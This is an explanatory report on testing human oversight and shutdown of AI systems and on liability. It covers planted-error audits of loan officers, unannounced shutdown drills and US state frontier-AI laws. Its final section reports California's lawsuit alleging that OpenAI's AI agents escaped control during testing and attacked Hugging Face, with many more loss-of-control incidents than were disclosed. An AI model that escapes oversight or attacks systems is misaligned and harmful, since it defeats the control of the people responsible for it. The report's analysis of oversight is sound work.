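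## Checking compliance and assigning liability

A company can have reviewers and a shutdown switch on paper but not in practice. Bauer argues that proof that a lender has assigned and trained reviewers is poor evidence of whether they could overturn a wrong output. To find out, an inspector has to study how the reviewers handled real files and then test them with fabricated ones.

### Reading the lender's records

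In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, Phiri (2026) distinguishes between recording that oversight occurred and showing what it looked like at a given decision. In Phiri's example, a clinician overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can prove the override happened, but often can't show what the clinician saw, which model version was running or whether intervention was possible at that moment. Another contributor, Royce Priem, points out that some of these facts exist only when the decision happens, so nobody can reconstruct them later.

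For each refusal, the lender's log should hold the score, the data shown to the officer and their dates, the software version, the documents she opened, her decision and her reason. It should also record when the refusal was sent to the applicant, because confirming a refusal after the applicant has received it does not count as a review.

Logs of time spent per file are useful but easy to inflate, since an officer can leave a file open without reading it. Payroll records are harder to fake. If one officer works 133 hours a month on 4,000 refusals, she averages at most two minutes a file, whatever the logs show. But the average can also mislead, because she might spend thirty seconds on each of 3,800 clear cases and half an hour on each of 200 doubtful ones. That would take about the same total time and probably be a good use of it. The inspector needs to compare the time spent on each file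 with how close its score was to the minimum.

A low reversal rate proves nothing alone. If officers reverse 8 of 4,000 refusals, the software may have made 8 mistakes and the officers caught them all. Or it made 100 and they caught 8, or the 8 reversals were themselves mistakes. If e is again the software's error rate, here among refusals, d the officers' detection rate and f their false alarm rate, the reversal rate R is:

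R = e × d + (1 − e) × f

The log gives only R. Planted errors give an estimate of d, and files known to be right give an estimate of f, after which the inspector can work out the remaining unknown:

e = (R − f) / (d − f)

If officers reverse 1.5% of the software's refusals overall, catch 40% of planted errors and overturn 0.5% of correct refusals, about 2.5% of the refusals are wrong, a figure the supplier may never have published. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If officers catch only 20% of real errors, the same reversal rate means that about 5% of refusals are wrong.

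### Planting 100 wrong decisions

Software already tests airport security staff this way by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A lender could run a similar test over a month.

1. An inspector writes 100 fictitious applications that deserve approval and marks each as refused. Each contains a fault that an officer can check, such as a three-year-old salary or a missed payment that belongs to someone else. She keeps the list to herself.
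2. The lender's engineers feed them into the queue, where they make up about 2.4% of the month's refusals. A flag that officers can't see stops any letter from going out.
3. At the end of the month, the inspector counts how many of the 100 the officers stopped.
4. She reports the rate with its margin of error, which at 95% confidence is roughly 1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/n), where n is the number of planted files.

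If the officers stop 40, their true detection rate is probably between 30% and 50%. At ten minutes a file, the test takes 17 hours of officers' time and costs about $830.

A pass mark has to allow for chance. If the regulator requires a detection rate above 60% and wants to be 95% sure of it, the officers must stop at least 69 of the 100 planted files. Officers who catch 70% of errors on average would fail that test more than a third of the time. With 400 planted files, the pass mark falls to 64%, or 257 files, and the same officers would almost always pass. The larger test costs about $3,300, which still seems cheap for a duty that costs the lender $400,000 a year.

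The total can also hide the most useful result, which is the kinds of error that officers miss. Suppose the 100 files contain four kinds of error, 25 of each, and the officers stop 24 of the old salaries, 16 of the misplaced payments and none of the rest. Their score is 40, but the lender probably needs a better screen for the two kinds that nobody notices. The test is also a poor way to judge individual officers, because with five officers, each sees only about 20 planted files and the margin of error for each is around 21 points.

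A manager who learns of the test may tell staff to be careful that month. The inspector can check for this by comparing the month with earlier ones. If reversals of real refusals double during the test, the officers' usual performance is probably worse than their score. She also needs to include files known to be right, because an officer who reversed everything would stop all 100.

### Timing a shutdown

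A company learns little about a real emergency from a shutdown drill that it schedules for a time when its best engineers are at their desks. A drill is more convincing if an outsider from the regulator or an audit firm chooses the time, perhaps 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and does not warn the staff on duty. The outsider makes a test account behave like an escaped agent, then records when someone notices, when a person with authority orders the stop, and when the model stops answering. Confirming the shutdown also requires sending requests from ordinary customer accounts and looking for programs that the model's agents started on other machines.

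A company that takes 50 minutes to notice a problem, 20 to decide what to do and 5 to stop the system could truthfully advertise a five-minute shutdown, so an outside assessor has to time all three stages.

A few successful shutdown drills are weak evidence that the next shutdown will work. If a company passes n independent drills, an inspector can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is 53% after four quarterly drills and just under 6% after 52 weekly ones. No company will turn its whole service off every week, but it could practise on one group of servers each week and on the full model a few times a year. The partial drills won't catch faults that appear only at full scale, such as a password system that stops along with the model.

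California's expert panel wants developers to demonstrate that they can shut models down, according to CalMatters, but the state hasn't enacted this.

### What the state laws make outsiders check

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares the three laws. Of the three, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

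| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the published framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

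The Illinois auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models, and according to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and explains each deviation. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state. The fine for skipping the audit is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million each time after that. For the model company in the running example, which earns about $5.5 million a day, the higher fine is roughly half a day's revenue.

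The audit's scope is a bigger weakness than the fines. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the audit tests compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks, and each developer writes its own framework. Suppose one developer promises weekly shutdown drills and misses ten, while a rival promises only to "consider appropriate containment measures". The auditor has to list the first developer's lapses and may find nothing wrong with the second. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, a framework must cover how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but an auditor will probably test a shutdown switch only if the developer has promised one in its framework.

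California chose to regulate AI auditors before requiring audits. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, lets a state agency designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and the procedures for removing a verifier. No company has to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive.

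An earlier version of the bill, described on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) page, offered developers much more. A court would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong incentive to get certified and an equally strong incentive to find a lenient certifier. The final version largely removes both.

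AB 1405 covers anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law. From 2029, these auditors must be on a public register. The enacted text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) page bars them from evaluating their own work, and from assigning an employee to audit a company where that person worked on the same subject in the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe what they couldn't assess and any gaps in the evidence they received. They must keep records for ten years, and the state can remove them from the register after giving notice and a chance to respond.

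Lawmakers also weakened one rule in AB 1405. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. Random Lengths News reports that Newsom has ordered agencies to fast-track both laws. Under the statutory dates, Illinois's first audits would take place a year before California's register opens.

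### Who chooses the auditor

All of these laws let the company choose and pay its auditor. SB 813 forbids payment that depends on the result, but auditors are still under pressure to keep clients happy. If four qualified firms share twelve developers equally, each firm has three clients and loses a third of its income if a dissatisfied client leaves.

The California panel's idea of having the state assign auditors would remove that threat, and there is good evidence for it from pollution audits. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random to some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, paid them from a common pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully than auditors whom factories hired themselves, and the factories they audited then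 polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't prove that assignment alone would work. Pollution auditors also take measurements that someone else can repeat. Evaluators of frontier models don't yet agree on what to measure, and there are few of them, so a random draw might assign an evaluator to a model it doesn't understand. Drawing from designated verifiers with suitable expertise, and having the state recheck a sample of their work, would keep most of the benefit. Officials would still need protection from lobbying over who gets on the list.

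Under the EU's AI Act, suppliers of loan-scoring software assess their own products before sale, so the first independent person to examine one may be an inspector following up a complaint.

### The person who takes the blame

When oversight fails, people often blame whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human supervisor of an automated system a "moral crumple zone" when that person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the supervisor similarly protects the system and the company behind it.

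Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the idea to a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona, in which the software of an Uber test car failed to classify a pedestrian correctly. The safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver was careless, but Uber had designed a job that consisted of passively watching a mostly reliable machine, and people doing that predictably stop paying attention.

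A loan officer can face a similar dilemma. If she overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, her manager will ask why she ignored the score. If she confirms a wrong refusal, she has signed off on it, but the mistake rarely comes to light because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Agreeing with the software is therefore safest for her.

Htin goes further and argues that a regulator who requires a task that people can't reliably perform is in effect requiring them to break the law. If officers catch 40 of the 100 wrong refusals a month, the other 60 go out with an officer's approval. A statute requiring the lender to "ensure that no applicant is wrongly refused" would put the lender in breach about three times every working day. This objection is strong against duties to achieve a result but much weaker against duties to make reasonable arrangements, such as the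 AI Act's requirement to appoint competent people and support them, because a lender can do that.

Liability under American negligence law depends mostly on whether a company's arrangements were reasonable. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. A monthly test with 100 planted errors would cost the lender about $10,000 a year. If each wrongful refusal costs the applicant $2,000, skipping the test is negligent if the test would have prevented more than five of the 1,200 wrongful refusals a year.

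The test gives odd results when nobody can check an AI system's output. Htin gives the example of an AI that detects tumours from patterns invisible to the human eye. The burden of checking it is close to infinite, so a court might find that no one was negligent even if a patient died. Htin proposes that when an AI system does unexplained harm, courts should presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised risk standard. He prefers this to strict liability, under which the developer would pay regardless of fault, because he thinks strict liability would discourage innovation and open-source development. His proposal puts the burden of proof on the party that can most easily make the system understandable. But a developer could meet that burden with thorough paperwork, which is the same problem inspectors face with the lender's signed files.

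The usual reply to the crumple zone argument is that unless a named person is responsible, large organisations will treat every failure as nobody's fault. A manager who may have to answer for a system has a reason to object in writing, demand more staff or refuse to switch it on. Since 2016, British banks have had to name a senior manager responsible for each main area of their business, and regulators can punish a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area.

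The two positions conflict less than they seem, because the British rule names people who control budgets. Naming only the officer would mostly protect the executive who sets her caseload. A legislature could instead make that executive answer for the lender's detection rate, and hold the officer responsible only for what she controls, such as signing a file she had time to read but never opened.

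### Fines and compensation in the EU

The AI Act's fines fall mainly on companies. A company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the high-risk duties, €35 million or 7% for using a prohibited system, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information, which would cover a lender that gave them falsified review logs. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a scoring supplier with a turnover of €40 million risks at most €1.2 million for breaching the high-risk duties. The fines for breaching those duties do not apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

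The fines go to public budgets, so a wrongly refused applicant gets none of the money. The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to get evidence and prove that someone's fault had harmed them. It withdrew the proposal in February 2025, and Bauer sees no replacement.

That leaves the revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must write into national law by 9 December 2026 and which applies to products sold after that date. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defect, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim shows that it is likely. A third party's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a faulty insulin pump proposes a dangerous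 dose and a nurse fails to notice, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation, so it has much less incentive to shift the blame onto the nurse.

The directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not purely financial loss. An injured patient can therefore use it, but a borrower who was refused a loan would have to sue the lender under data protection or discrimination law. She would have to show that the lender broke a rule and that the breach caused her financial or other damage.

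### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the first state lawsuit over the summer's cyberattacks by AI agents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. He relied on two laws written long before modern AI, against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It therefore rejects the idea that the agents simply went rogue. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it monitored its tests closely.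 The complaint names two OpenAI entities as defendants and leaves room to add up to 100 others.

According to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but it told investigators there had been more than 80. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap is still a good reason to give inspectors access to internal logs.

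The state wants up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, along with restitution, the surrender of profits and a court order to change OpenAI's practices. The penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counts, two defendants would owe at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted each misled customer in false advertising cases, and a million misled subscribers would bring the maximum to $5 billion. The court order probably matters more than the penalty, since a judge could impose monitoring and containment that no AI statute yet requires.

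In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI said the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That argument may help OpenAI with the public, but common practice is not a complete defence in negligence law. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held a tugboat company liable for lacking working radios, although few tugboats had them, because a whole industry can lag behind what is reasonable. A judge deciding whether OpenAI's testing was unfair may reason similarly, although California's suit isn't a negligence claim.

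The nuisance claim is difficult for a different reason: the state has to show a continuing danger, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted two and a half days and ended in July. This is presumably why the complaint lists later incidents. The deception claim looks easier to prove if OpenAI's internal records contradict its public assurances. But if it succeeds, lawyers will probably advise other companies to promise less about human oversight, which would also make their audits in Illinois easier.
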